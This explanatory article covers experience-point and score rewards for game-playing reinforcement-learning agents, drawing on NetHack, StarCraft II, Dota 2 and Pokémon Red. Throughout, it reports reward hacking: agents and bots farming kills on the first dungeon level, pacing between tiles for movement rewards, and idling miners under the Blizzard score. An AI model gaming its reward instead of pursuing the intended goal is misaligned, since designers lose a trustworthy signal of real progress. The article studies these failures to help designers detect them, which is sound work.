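# Experience points as a training reward for game agents: how progress rewards are gamed or wrongly weighted

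## What an experience-point reward is and why designers use one

Experience points (XP) are points that a game character earns by defeating enemies or completing tasks, and that raise the character's level. The tabletop game Dungeons & Dragons introduced them, and most computer role-playing games now use them. Researchers who train a program to play one of these games need a number for the program to increase, and the game already tracks XP or a similar number, such as the character's level or the score. Rewarding XP helps because an untrained program almost never wins a long game, and so learns almost nothing from a reward for winning. But a program can also become very good at collecting XP without making progress in the game.

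### How an agent learns from reward

The method is reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The game is its environment. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as the picture on the screen, and chooses an action, such as a button press. The environment then returns a new observation and a reward. A run of steps from start to finish, such as one play of the game, is an episode. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called its policy. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

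"More reward" means more over the whole run. What training pushes up is the return, the sum of an agent's rewards over an episode, in which later rewards usually count for less. OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL*, an introductory guide, gives it in this form:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward that arrives t steps after the start, and γ is the discount factor, a number of at most 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps adds about 0.37 to the return. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook uses one less power of γ for each reward, which divides every return by γ and doesn't change how policies compare.

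An exercise in the same chapter shows why designers discount rewards. A designer gives a maze robot +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and finds that the robot stops improving. An escape after ten steps and an escape after ten thousand both return exactly 1, so the reward doesn't favour the quicker one. Any γ below 1 fixes this, and also keeps the return finite when a run has no end. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever, starting immediately, adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. An endless series of small rewards can therefore be compared with a single large one.

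### What experience points do for human players

Game designers invented experience points (XP) for human players. *Game Reward Systems* (Wang and Sun, 2011), a survey of the rewards games give players, distinguishes XP from scores. A score records how well someone played and mostly doesn't affect play itself. XP belong to the character, and they make later tasks easier by raising the character's abilities. They also unlock regions that players cannot explore below a certain level. Wang and Sun add that players rarely use XP to rank one another, since XP reflect time and effort more than skill. This is a concern for anyone who wants to use XP to judge how well an agent plays, because an agent can gain XP just by playing longer.

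In *Do levels suck?*, the game designer Raph Koster explains that Richard Bartle put levels into MUD1, an early multiplayer text game, because they gave players clear and regular feedback on their advancement. In Dungeons & Dragons, a human referee had awarded XP for anything that seemed to deserve recognition. Computer games had no referee, and Koster writes that XP became "nothing more than a weighted count of creatures killed". He overstates this a little, since he also lists games that awarded XP for entering new rooms or finishing quests. Still, a fixed table had replaced a person in deciding which deeds earned credit, so players could keep gaining XP by repeating the same ones.

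People cope with this because they know what the game is about. Many spend days killing the same monsters, but usually to become strong enough for whatever comes next. An agent that learns from reward alone has only the number to guide it. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of accounts of AI systems that surprised their makers, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that a game built to teach and reward people does not necessarily give a learning agent an effective signal. In the best-known case, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a boat in the racing game CoastRunners outscored human players without finishing the race.

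### Why designers use the counter anyway

In their chapter, Sutton and Barto advise against rewarding subgoals. They say a chess agent should be rewarded only for winning, not for taking pieces or controlling the centre, because it might otherwise find a way to take pieces even if it loses the game. In their view, designers should use the reward to specify what they want achieved and put hints about how to achieve it elsewhere, such as in the agent's initial policy.

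Following the advice literally produces a sparse reward, one that arrives rarely, typically only for winning or losing. Learning depends on differences in return. An agent that starts by pressing buttons more or less at random and never wins gets zero in every episode, so it has no basis for preferring one action to another. In the dungeon game NetHack, for example, completing the game is easy to detect but happens too rarely to learn from, so researchers commonly train on the score instead.

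*Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same difficulty in a role-playing game whose major objectives take a person hours to reach. The agent receives a dense (frequent) reward for small steps of progress. It gets 2 for each completed event, such as a battle with a rival trainer or a step in a quest, and 0.005 for each map coordinate it has not yet visited in that episode. Without the reward for new coordinates, the agent learned a policy that hardly got beyond the starting town. *PokeRL* (2026), a project on the same game, gives larger rewards for movement, with 1 for each new tile and 10 for each new map. It also uses small penalties, between 0.02 and 0.2, to discourage standing still, pressing the same button repeatedly and walking in loops.

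None of these rewards is for finishing the game. Finishing is the intended goal, which is what the designer wants the agent to achieve, whether or not the reward expresses it. The points for new tiles and completed events are a proxy reward, a measurable substitute for the intended goal. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) give two reasons for using a proxy: it may be easier to measure than the real objective, or easier to optimise. Outside games, the first reason is often the more important one. A video site, for example, cannot observe its users' well-being, so it counts minutes watched. In games, the reason is mostly the second. The software can detect a win, but an agent that never wins cannot learn from a reward for winning.

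XP are a dense reward and, for a designer who wants the game finished, also a proxy. A dense reward can also measure the designer's goal directly. For example, if the designer wants a robot to escape a maze quickly, the robot can lose 1 for every step it takes before it escapes.

### When the proxy and the goal disagree

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming or reward gaming, is obtaining high reward in a way that fails the intended goal. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) defines it similarly, as doing well by the proxy reward and poorly by the true reward. Despite the word "hacking", the agent need not be cunning or know that anyone wanted something else, because it is doing what training pushed it to do.

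*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a proxy reward and a true reward as hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. If every possible policy is allowed, including those that choose partly at random, the only unhackable pairs are those that rank all policies identically and those in which one reward rates every policy the same. Nearly any XP reward is therefore hackable, so the label cannot distinguish a counter that works well enough from one that ruins the agent. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* makes the same objection, that hackability does not establish whether the policy that training actually produces does good or harm. Someone setting a reward needs to find this out, and the answer depends on what the counter measures and how heavily the reward weighs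 it.

Pan and colleagues distinguish three faults that a reward such as an experience-point counter can have. The first, ontological misspecification, is measuring the wrong thing. Their example is a traffic controller that should shorten commutes but is rewarded for the average speed of the cars. The second, misweighting, is measuring the right things but giving them the wrong weights. Commuting time and hard acceleration may both matter, for example, but the penalty on acceleration is too small. The third, scope, is measuring only part of the area that matters, as when a city monitors speed on its highways and pushes congestion into side streets. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) still cites this division.

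Skalse and colleagues illustrate the difference with a cleaning robot. Suppose a clean attic is truly worth 1, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 3, while the proxy gives 1 for any room. The proxy includes everything that matters but weights it wrongly. It gives 2 for the attic and bedroom together, which are truly worth 2.5, and only 1 for the kitchen, which is truly worth 3, so it ranks the worse choice higher. If the kitchen's true value were 2, the same proxy would be harmless, because it would not reverse the order of any two sets of rooms. A wrong weight does damage only when the error is large enough to reverse a choice. Leaving something out can also be harmless. If all three rooms are truly worth 1, a proxy that omits the kitchen reverses nothing, but one that rewards only the attic ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

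Pan and colleagues trained agents on nine faulty rewards, in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy and insulin dosing and in an Atari game. They found that five lowered the true reward: three of the four that measured the wrong thing, one of the four with wrong weights, and the only one with the wrong scope. Nine hand-built rewards are too few to show that wrong weights are generally the milder fault. In the Atari game, a reward that gave too little weight to its penalty for jerky movement worked well at first but lowered the true reward after longer training.

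Whether an XP reward measures the wrong thing or has the wrong weight determines what kind of repair can work. If XP are the agent's only reward and the goal is to finish the game, the reward measures the wrong thing, and multiplying it by any positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. If the agent is also rewarded for finishing, the relative weight of the two rewards matters, and a smaller reward per kill may be enough. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because when the designer places no value on kills themselves, a reward for them can be described either as measuring the wrong thing or as having a weight that should be zero.

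### From counter to reward

Turning a counter into a reward takes a few lines of code. After each step the environment reads the counter, subtracts the value it had one step earlier, and multiplies the difference by a weight:

reward = weight × (XP after the step − XP before the step)

If a kill raises the character's XP from 340 to 352 and the reward weight is 0.1, the agent receives a reward of 1.2 on that step and none on steps without a kill. In *PokeRL*, the environment reads the player's position, current map, party size and battle state from fixed addresses in the game's memory. It computes rewards from these values but doesn't pass them directly to the policy, so the reward can depend on a value the agent never observes.

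Rewarding the increase in XP at each step credits each gain once, when it happens. If the environment rewarded the running total instead, the agent would be rewarded again for its first kill on every later step, even while standing still. Without discounting, the intermediate XP totals cancel, so the episode's total reward is the weight times the XP gained between the first step and the last. With discounting, XP gained early counts for more than XP gained late.

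The same form works for other counters, with a complication when the counter can fall. The healing reward in *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* adds up each party member's change in health over a step, as a fraction of the maximum, and multiplies the sum by 2.5. It applies only when health goes up, so gains and losses no longer cancel, and an agent that loses health and regains it is rewarded for the recovery but not penalized for the loss. XP seldom fall, so designers who use them rarely have to decide how to treat losses.

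### A toy dungeon

A very small game is enough to work out how an experience-point reward affects an agent's best policy. The agent starts 20 steps from a door. Going through the door gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, so the agent can earn nothing more.

There is also a slime where the agent starts. It is a weak monster that reappears after each death, so the agent can kill one every 5 steps, starting at step 5. Each kill adds 2 XP. The environment multiplies the increase in XP by a weight to get the reward, so at a weight of 1 each kill gives a reward of 2. The door is 20 steps from the start, and fighting brings the agent no closer to it. The episode ends only when the agent reaches the door or, if the designer sets a step limit, when the agent reaches that limit.

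The return formula discounts a reward at step 20 by a factor of γ²⁰. The designer wants the agent to leave by the door and values killing slimes only if it helps the agent do so.

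## Checking that the game's counter measures the goal

In the toy dungeon, killing slimes and reaching the door are clearly different things. Real games count many kinds of action in one number, so a designer has to work out what goes into that number to find out how an agent could raise it. NetHack is an unusually well-documented example. Its players have published the scoring rules and the source code, researchers have trained agents on its score for years, and in 2021 several hundred people entered a competition that ranked programs by that score.

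NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 in which letters and symbols stand for monsters and objects. The hero must go down through more than 50 dungeon levels, take the Amulet of Yendor from the bottom, escape with it and offer it to a god, which players call ascending. The software generates a new dungeon for every game, and death is final. *diff History for Neural Language Agents* (2023) reports that about 0.96% of games on one public server in January 2024 ended in ascension.

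In *The NetHack Learning Environment*, Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) released software that lets a program play the full game of NetHack. They would consider the game solved once an agent ascends ten times in a row with random characters. They did not expect this to happen in the foreseeable future, so they recommended comparing agents by in-game score in the meantime. Their score task rewards the agent at each step by the increase in score.

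### What the score contains

NetHack has two kinds of level. The dungeon level is how deep the hero is, and the experience level is how strong the hero has become by earning XP. NetHackWiki, the players' reference site, lists everything that adds to the score. For most of a game the list comes down to this:

score = 4 × XP earned + 50 × (deepest dungeon level − 1) + gold gained + small bonuses

The bonuses include 10 points for identifying a potion by drinking it. Each dungeon level beyond the twentieth adds 1,000 points, up to 10,000. Ascending usually doubles the hero's total.

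NetHackWiki's *Source:NetHack 3.4.3/src/exper.c*, an annotated copy of part of the game's code, confirms the factor of 4. It also shows how much XP a kill gives: 1 plus the square of the monster's level, with extra for speed, armour and dangerous attacks. A jackal is a level-0 monster, so killing one gives 1 XP and 4 points. A new dungeon level gives 50 points. Twelve jackals fall just short of that and thirteen exceed it. (The code is from version 3.4.3 and the learning environment runs 3.6.6, so details may differ.)

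Jackals are also the least efficient monsters to kill for points. Killing a level-4 monster gives at least 17 XP, or 68 points, which is more than the score for reaching a new dungeon level.

The reward the agent receives may also differ from the score on the screen, so a designer who checks only the game's rules can miss how gains are weighted. Küttler and colleagues passed each reward r through the function tanh(r/100), which flattens large values and keeps the reward from exceeding 1. A gain of 50 points becomes about 0.46 and a jackal's 4 points become about 0.04, so the relative value of small gains hardly changes. But reaching dungeon level 21 adds 1,050 points to the score, and the agent's reward for this is only a little more than twice its reward for reaching level 2.

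Küttler and colleagues also trained agents on other rewards, which makes it possible to see what the score picks up. These are their results for one character, a human monk, averaged over the last 1,000 episodes:

| Reward during training | Score | Dungeon level | Experience level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in score | 748 | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| Newly uncovered map squares | 372 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| Gold collected | 307 | 4.2 | 1.8 |

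The agent trained on score has twice the score of the agent trained to uncover the map, but it gets barely any deeper. Under the formula, each earns roughly 220 points for depth, so nearly all of the difference must come from fighting. The two agents look about equal at getting toward the amulet, although someone who saw only the first column would conclude that the map-uncovering agent was half as good.

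With the tourist, one of the weakest characters, the agent trained on score averaged 11 points and hardly left the first dungeon level. The agent trained to uncover the map scored higher, averaging 105 points and dungeon level 2.7. The score-trained agent did worse because of scarce reward rather than gaming, since a tourist who can barely win a fight gets very few points to learn from, whereas new map squares are everywhere.

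### What competitors did with the score

The organisers of the NetHack Challenge at NeurIPS 2021 asked for programs that could win the game. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that they ranked submissions by number of ascensions (wins), then by median score, then by mean score. In the final phase, each submission played 4,096 games with heroes of varying roles.

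The ranking put ascension, the intended goal, first, but no entry ascended, so the median score decided the order. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median of 5,300, which Hambro and colleagues place just above a beginner's score. The lowest score with which a player can ascend is 12,200, and a sample of 20,000 winning human games averaged 6.98 million.

The score of 12,200 consists of 50 × 44 = 2,200 points for depth, when the dungeon is at its shallowest and the amulet lies on level 45, plus a bonus of 10,000 for levels beyond 20. NetHackWiki reports that a few experts have won with this score on purpose by avoiding killing anything, dropping all gold before the end and changing alignment so that the game does not double the total. In an average human win, depth contributes well under 1% of the points, so the score mostly measures everything else the player did.

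Ranking by the median also gave teams a reason to focus on weaker characters. For example, raising a strong Valkyrie's score from 30,000 to 300,000 would not change the median, but raising a feeble tourist's from 1,000 to 6,000 could lift it. Hambro and colleagues found that many teams had therefore concentrated on their weaker characters. Some kept the hero on the top levels of the dungeon, away from dangerous monsters. Others ended a game once it had passed a certain score, which saved time in an evaluation with a time limit.

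A hero who stays near the top of the dungeon instead of exploring runs out of food. AutoAscend's heroes were most often fainting from hunger when they died (32% of games). The organisers concluded that many teams had raised the score "at the expense of progressing into the dungeon", and wanted future contests to use a measure closer to progress, perhaps a list of achievements.

Programmers wrote the leading entries by hand, so these were not learning agents that discovered a loophole. The top three places went to symbolic bots, which follow explicit rules, and the best of them had nearly three times the median score of the best neural entry, RAPH. Even RAPH was a hybrid, with a trained network for fighting and hand-written rules for exploring and for deciding which skill to use. RAPH is one of the entries whose games show signs of being confined to the first level, and Hambro and colleagues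 describe such confinement as intentional.

People read the ranking rule and wrote programs to suit it, and some of those programs contained a neural network. Competent programmers who used no learning algorithm also found it worthwhile to have their programs loiter on the first level. When a trained agent does the same, the challenge suggests checking the score before trying a different learning algorithm.

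### When staying on the first level is preparation

Staying on the first level can make sense. AutoAscend stays there until its hero reaches experience level 8, then starts to descend. Human players also build up strength first, because monsters on deeper levels are harder to beat.

During the waiting, a hero who reaches experience level 8 by fighting earns 5,120 points without going downstairs. The game's code requires 20 XP for level 2 and doubles the requirement at each level up to 1,280 XP for level 8, and each XP is worth 4 points. AutoAscend's median score in the challenge was 5,300. That would fit a typical game that ended at about the time the waiting did, although the closeness of the two numbers doesn't prove it.

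*NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023) gives more direct evidence from 3,402 games. AutoAscend's games fell into two groups. In one, the hero spent a very large number of turns on dungeon level 1 and avoided going deeper before the game ended. In the other, the hero went down quickly and got as far as level 11. The same rule led to both outcomes, and in the first group the hero prepared until the game ended without ever using the preparation.

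There are arguments for leaving both earlier and later than level 8. A stronger hero survives more fights, but the game also sends stronger monsters against a hero with a higher experience level, and food runs down while the hero waits. Küttler and colleagues note that some human players put off levelling up because of the stronger monsters. A programmer could find the best level by running the bot with departure at levels 4, 6, 8 and 10 and counting how many heroes reach, for example, dungeon level 10. Comparing scores would not work, because waiting raises the score whether or not it helps later.

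The doubling requirement also gives a way to tell preparation from farming, which is repeatedly collecting points from an easy, renewable source instead of advancing. A new hero must kill 20 jackals to reach experience level 2, but a hero at level 8 must kill another 1,280 to reach level 9. Each jackal still adds 4 points to the score but by then does almost nothing for the hero, so a program that keeps killing jackals gains little besides score. At the usual 50 points per dungeon level, 1,280 jackals add as much to the score as reaching 102 new levels, about twice as many as the dungeon has.

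Killing an endless supply of monsters can also serve the goal. BotHack, an older hand-written bot, used a trick called pudding farming, in which it made black puddings multiply and killed them in large numbers for XP and the items they left. This strengthened the hero and made late fights considerably easier. The farming was preparation because the bot went on to those fights. NetHack's developers have since disabled the trick.

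An agent trained by imitation can learn to wait for monsters on an early level but fail to go deeper afterwards. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) started from a neural network that other researchers had trained to imitate AutoAscend on 115 billion recorded steps. Playing a human monk, the network scored over 5,000 points and rarely left the first dungeon level. Depth adds no points there and gold adds few, so nearly all of the score must have come from fighting whatever appeared on that level. At 4 points per XP, that is about 1,250 XP, just short of experience level 8.

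This is good evidence that an agent can reach a respectable score without making progress, but weaker evidence that training on score causes the problem, since the network had only copied another program's moves. Wołczyk and colleagues say the network failed to descend because it copied imperfectly, and its small errors added up until it seldom reached the deeper levels.

They then trained the network further by reinforcement learning, with an added penalty for departing from what it had learned by imitation. The score doubled to over 10,000 and the agent visited more dungeon levels, so score and progress improved together. Without the penalty, performance deteriorated. One skill at risk was solving Sokoban, a branch of the dungeon with box-pushing puzzles. Solving it brings no immediate reward, so the agent turned to actions that were rewarded sooner, although the researchers thought losing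 the skill would hurt it in the long term.

### A measure built from human games

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *BALROG*, a set of six games for testing language models, replaced the NetHack score altogether. They objected that players can win with anything from a few hundred thousand points to several million, so the total says little about how far a game has got. Their alternative uses records of human games. For each dungeon level, they worked out what share of the human games that reached it ended in ascension, and they did the same for each experience level. An agent's progress is the higher of the two values:

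progress = 100 × max[ P(win | d), P(win | x) ]

Here d is the deepest dungeon level the agent reached, x is the highest experience level, and each P is the estimated chance that a human player who got that far went on to win. The starting position counts as 0% and ascension as 100%. In the 2024 NetHack tests, the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged about 1.5%.

This measure removes some of the score's worst features. Gold and identified potions no longer count. Killing another jackal counts only if it brings the hero to a new experience level, and each level takes twice as much XP as the last. Progress is also tied to winning, at least among human players, whereas the game's developers just chose the 50 points for a new dungeon level.

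Researchers still use it alongside the score. Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, compared language models that chose individual NetHack commands with models that could call ready-made routines, such as one for exploring and one for fighting. Because the score does not always agree with winning, they reported three measures. Averaged over 14 models without further training, the results were:

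| Measure | Individual commands | Ready-made routines | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game score | 83.9 | 318.3 | 3.8 |
| *BALROG* progress | 0.69% | 1.98% | 2.9 |
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.19 | 2.88 | 2.4 |

The routines do better on all three measures, but the improvement looks larger in the score than in the other two. Only about 94 of the 318 points come from depth.

Cupiał and colleagues also trained two small models by reinforcement learning, with the change in score as the reward, and again measured depth. Measuring depth separately is sensible because it can reveal an agent that has stopped progressing while its reward still rises. In this experiment, the score reward did lead the agents deeper, and the models that used routines gained on average 7.2 times as much depth as those limited to individual commands. But training lasted only 264 updates, and the agents were near the top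 of the dungeon, where going down a level is a fairly easy way to gain 50 points. The experiment therefore doesn't establish what a much longer run would produce.

The *BALROG* progress measure is reliable partly because nobody has been trying to raise it, so training on it instead of the score could make it less reliable. As a reward, it would have two obvious weaknesses, and an agent would need to exploit only one of them because the formula takes the higher of two values.

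An agent could run for the stairs on every level and ignore everything else. A person who reaches dungeon level 10 has usually gathered equipment and strength on the way, and has a certain chance of winning, based on the human records. An agent that arrives at level 10 with a starting character would be credited with the same chance, although it would probably die within a few turns. It could also get there partly by accident, since heroes sometimes fall through holes to a lower level.

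An agent could also stay upstairs and raise its experience level. The imitation network that rarely left the first dungeon level would have earned credit this way, for being close to experience level 8. An agent could still game this measure by killing jackals, but the doubling XP requirement makes that slow, so it works far less well than it does on the score.

Estimating the chance of winning from depth and experience level together would prevent the simplest ways of gaming either one. The estimate for a hero on dungeon level 10 would then take into account that the hero still has a beginner's experience level. But few human games would match such a combination, so the estimate would be least certain in the situations an agent might seek out.

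### A test for any counter

The progress measure's curves describe people who were trying to win. Their experience levels, depth and gold all rise together as side effects of playing well. An agent rewarded for one of these has no reason to increase the others, which is a general problem with using such measures as rewards.

Hambro and colleagues defended the score, with reservations, by pointing out that winning games average 6.98 million points while the minimum is only 12,200. This shows that people who win usually score highly. Someone choosing a reward needs to know the converse, whether a program that scores highly will be on its way to winning, and needs to know it for a program that cares about nothing else. A sample of winning human games can't answer either part. (One formal definition of reward hacking starts from a correlation of this kind and asks what happens to it under optimisation;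 it belongs with the methods of repair.)

The useful test is therefore whether the counter still tracks the goal when someone tries only to raise it. Much of this can be checked without training an agent. A designer can start by finding the easiest renewable source of points and working out how much of it equals one step of real progress. In NetHack, killing 13 jackals earns about as many points as descending one dungeon level.

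The next step is to compare the highest value the counter could reach without any progress with its lowest value in a game that achieves the goal. A NetHack hero who earns 3,050 XP on the first dungeon level has 12,200 points, as many as the lowest-scoring win. A hero with that much XP is at experience level 9, only one level above the point at which AutoAscend stops waiting. If a game without progress can score as high as a win, the counter alone can't separate success from failure. The toy dungeon also fails this check, because XP from slimes has no upper bound without a step limit.

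After that, a person can spend an afternoon trying to raise the number by any means. The NetHack Challenge was effectively a large version of this test, with $20,000 in prizes, and it showed that staying on the first level was attractive even though the organisers ranked winning above everything else. NetHackWiki records a tournament game in which a player used a bug to duplicate gold and finished with 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 points, the largest score the game could hold. The player also ascended, which is how NetHack is won, but the score would not have shown how well they played.

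A counter that fails the test can still be worth using. The monks that Küttler and colleagues trained on score went down more than four levels, which is real improvement for an agent that cannot yet leave the first level. The test gives an idea of how and where the counter will stop being useful. NetHack's score may stop being useful on any level where the agent can win its fights at little risk, because it can keep earning points there.

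Some measures do pass this check. NetHack players who distrust the game's score can rank one another by NetHackWiki's *Z-score*, which rises only when a player ascends (wins the game). A player's first win with a given role is worth 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, so four wins as a wizard and one as a priest total 3.08. The shrinking values discourage repeating the easiest role. As a training reward, the Z-score shares the drawback of every reward given only for winning, which is that agents that never win score zero, as all 483 entrants in the NetHack Challenge would have.

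## Choosing between rewards for progress and a reward for winning

If the reward is for winning, an agent can't earn it by killing jackals on the first level, but in a long game an untrained agent may never earn it. A designer therefore has to weigh how closely the reward matches the goal against how often the agent will receive it.

### Why a reward for winning is hard to learn from

An agent rewarded only for winning has to get its first win by chance. The agent in *PokeRL* chooses among seven actions. If a task required one exact sequence of ten, an agent pressing buttons at random would get it right about once in 282 million attempts (7¹⁰). Real games can be won with many different sequences, so the odds are better than that, but each additional thing the agent has to get right lowers them.

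Credit assignment is the problem of determining which of an agent's actions helped it win. In Dota 2, two teams of five fight to destroy the main building in each other's base, and OpenAI (2018) reported that its agent made about 20,000 moves per game. A reward for winning gives a single number for all of those moves. Training makes the actions in a won game more likely, including the blunders. The useful actions stand out only over many games, because they occur more often in wins than in losses.

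Many training methods also work on short slices of play. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) used slices of 40 steps in *StarCraft II*, for agents that acted about three times a second. A 30-minute game then has more than 120 slices, and a reward for winning appears only in the last. For the others, the agent relies on its own estimate of the return still to come. These estimates start as guesses. Over many games, they become informative first near the end of the game and then progressively closer to the opening.

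The discount factor limits how far back it can usefully spread. A rough measure of how far ahead an agent plans is

horizon ≈ 1/(1 − γ)

in steps. A reward three horizons away counts for only about 5% of its value. With γ = 0.997, the horizon is 1/0.003, or about 333 steps. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, give a γ of about 0.99984 for OpenAI Five, the system that beat the Dota 2 world champions that year. Its horizon was about 6,300 steps, which is 14 minutes of play at 7.5 steps a second. With γ = 0.997 it would have been 44 seconds.

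At the start of a 20,000-step game, OpenAI Five's discount factor reduces the value of a final win to about 4% of its full value. With a discount factor of 0.997, the win would be worth less than a billionth of a billionth of its full value, so the agent would need rewards that come sooner.

A longer horizon can help an agent that already plays well. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) resumed training a skilled agent with several horizons. The agent won more often with longer horizons, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes), although the gains shrank. OpenAI Five itself began training with a horizon of 60 seconds and finished at 840 seconds.

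### Direct comparisons in StarCraft II

In StarCraft II, players mine resources, build an army and win by destroying all of the opponent's buildings. Vinyals and colleagues trained agents against the game's easiest built-in opponent with two rewards. One was 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The other was the change in the score that Blizzard, the game's developer, shows players at the end of a game. They tried three network designs, with 100 runs for each method and 600 million steps per run. No agent won a game with either reward.

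The Blizzard score adds up a player's own resources, upgrades, units and buildings. Mining raises it and losing units lowers it, while spending minerals on a soldier leaves it unchanged. Destroying enemy buildings is how a player wins, but it adds nothing to the score, so the score discourages attacking. Most agents trained on the score kept their starting workers mining and built nothing else. These agents didn't learn to raise the score further by building more workers, which would have mined more.

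A year later, Pang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft*, trained an agent that won 93% of its games against the strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat. They had made the problem much easier by having the agent choose about once a second from ready-made sequences of clicks taken from expert games, and fight with only two types of soldier on a small map. The agent also practised on weaker opponents first.

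In this setting, the win-or-loss reward did about as well as a hand-made reward against weak opponents, but relatively poorly against the strongest non-cheating one. The hand-made reward combined the final result and a time penalty with rewards for measures such as the number of workers and soldiers. The Blizzard score was still a bad guide, because an agent pursuing it against a weak opponent could pass up its best opportunity to win, which was to attack the enemy base.

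Pang and colleagues also tried a reward that combined the final result with parts of Blizzard's more detailed score, including the value of enemy units and buildings destroyed. It did only slightly worse than their best version. Because they added the final result and the detailed parts at the same time, the comparison doesn't show which of the two improved the score as a reward.

By 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II at a professional level, with help from records of human games. The failures of 2017 are therefore evidence about the methods of that time, not evidence that the game is too hard to learn.

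### Direct comparisons in Dota 2 and Pokémon Red

OpenAI got better results with a reward for winning. Its agent for one-on-one Dota 2 normally received extra rewards for kills, last hits (killing blows) and similar achievements. In one experiment, OpenAI based the reward only on whether the agent won or lost. Training was about ten times slower, and progress partly levelled off midway, but the agent reached 70 on TrueSkill, a rating system based on game results. OpenAI described this as semi-professional level. Its best agent trained with the extra rewards reached 90.

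The choice of opponent probably explains much of the difference from StarCraft. OpenAI's agent learned by playing against itself, so every game that ended in a victory gave it both a win and a loss to compare, even early on when it played badly. The StarCraft agents of 2017 faced a fixed opponent they never beat. Self-play makes the first win easy, but it doesn't solve credit assignment, which may be why training was still so much slower.

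Berner and colleagues later repeated the experiment on a small scale with teams of five. Their agent, rewarded only for the result, reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, compared with about 100 for a hand-written program that could beat beginners and 254 for the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions. These ratings aren't comparable with those from the one-against-one game. The agent needed far more play to learn than one trained with the full reward. It was weaker early in the game but coordinated fights well near the end, as one would expect if actions close to the result are the easiest to credit.

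The experiment changed the reward and also lengthened the horizon from 180 seconds to an hour, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. But rewarding only the win arguably requires a longer horizon. In a 45-minute game, a 180-second horizon would have discounted the result to almost nothing until the last few minutes.

*PokeRL* (2026) also reports problems with both rare and frequent rewards in the same game, using less computing power. OpenAI's one-against-one experiment used 4,500 processor cores, while *PokeRL* ran four copies of Pokémon Red on one machine. When the developers rewarded only rare events, the returns fluctuated wildly and the agent's policy failed to improve. When they gave small rewards for movement, the agent sometimes paced between two tiles to collect them. These are preliminary observations without published figures, so they are weaker evidence than the Dota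 2 results.

### The arguments for each

A designer who rewards only the win specifies the goal and leaves the method open. This matters because people are bad at specifying methods. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 reinforcement learning experts to train an agent in a simple grid world. The agent had to avoid hunger for as many steps as possible, but could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. More than half of the experts (53%) wrote a reward whose best policy differed significantly from what they intended.

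Booth and colleagues found that the experts tended to judge how good each situation was on its own, whereas an agent adds up the rewards over the whole episode. Giving some reward for being hungry but not thirsty seems reasonable, because that is better than being both hungry and thirsty. But if that reward is as high as the reward for having eaten, the agent's best policy is to farm it by staying at the water and drinking repeatedly.

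Each extra reward is also another thing a designer can get wrong. In 2018 OpenAI fixed a bug that had given its Dota 2 agent a large penalty for reaching level 25. A reward for winning alone can't contain this kind of error. The agent had been beating good amateur players despite the bug, so its wins didn't show that the reward was correct.

The best reply is that a correct reward is useless to an agent that never receives it. Booth and colleagues point out that even Sutton and Barto, despite their advice, add an exploration bonus to the reward of one of their example agents. The Dota 2 experiments are the strongest evidence for rewarding only the win, but they used self-play and a great deal of computing. If training takes a month with extra rewards and is ten times slower without them, rewarding only the win would take ten months.

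The argument for dense rewards is that they make learning possible, or at least practical. OpenAI's experience with Dota 2 suggests that some of them mainly save time. OpenAI used a special reward to teach its one-against-one agent creep blocking, which means slowing down one's own side's minor units. Later, a team member left a two-against-two agent training while he was on vacation, and it learned the technique without that reward.

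But learning faster doesn't help if the agent learns the wrong thing. The Blizzard score gave agents frequent feedback, and they learned to leave their workers alone. A designer can also make wins more common without rewarding anything else, for example by using self-play, choosing weaker opponents, as Pang and colleagues did, or starting the agent closer to the goal. *PokeRL* runs separate training from each of three saved positions, and the last is the start of the first battle against a rival. After 500,000 steps, its agent won about half of those battles, although it also received rewards for progress during them.

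Before choosing, a designer can estimate how often the untrained agent wins by running it for 1,000 episodes and counting the wins. If there are none, the chance of winning is probably below 0.3% per episode. Whether that is too low for a win reward depends on how many episodes the designer can run, since even a 0.1% chance gives about 1,000 wins in a million episodes.

### Rewards that fall in between

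Milestone rewards are a middle option between a running XP count and a single reward at the end. The agent is rewarded only once per episode for each milestone, such as reaching a new area or beating a particular boss. More milestones make the reward denser, and a designer can choose to add them only where the agent gets stuck. Many reward functions combine these types. OpenAI Five's, for example, included XP, one-off rewards for destroying towers, and a reward for winning.

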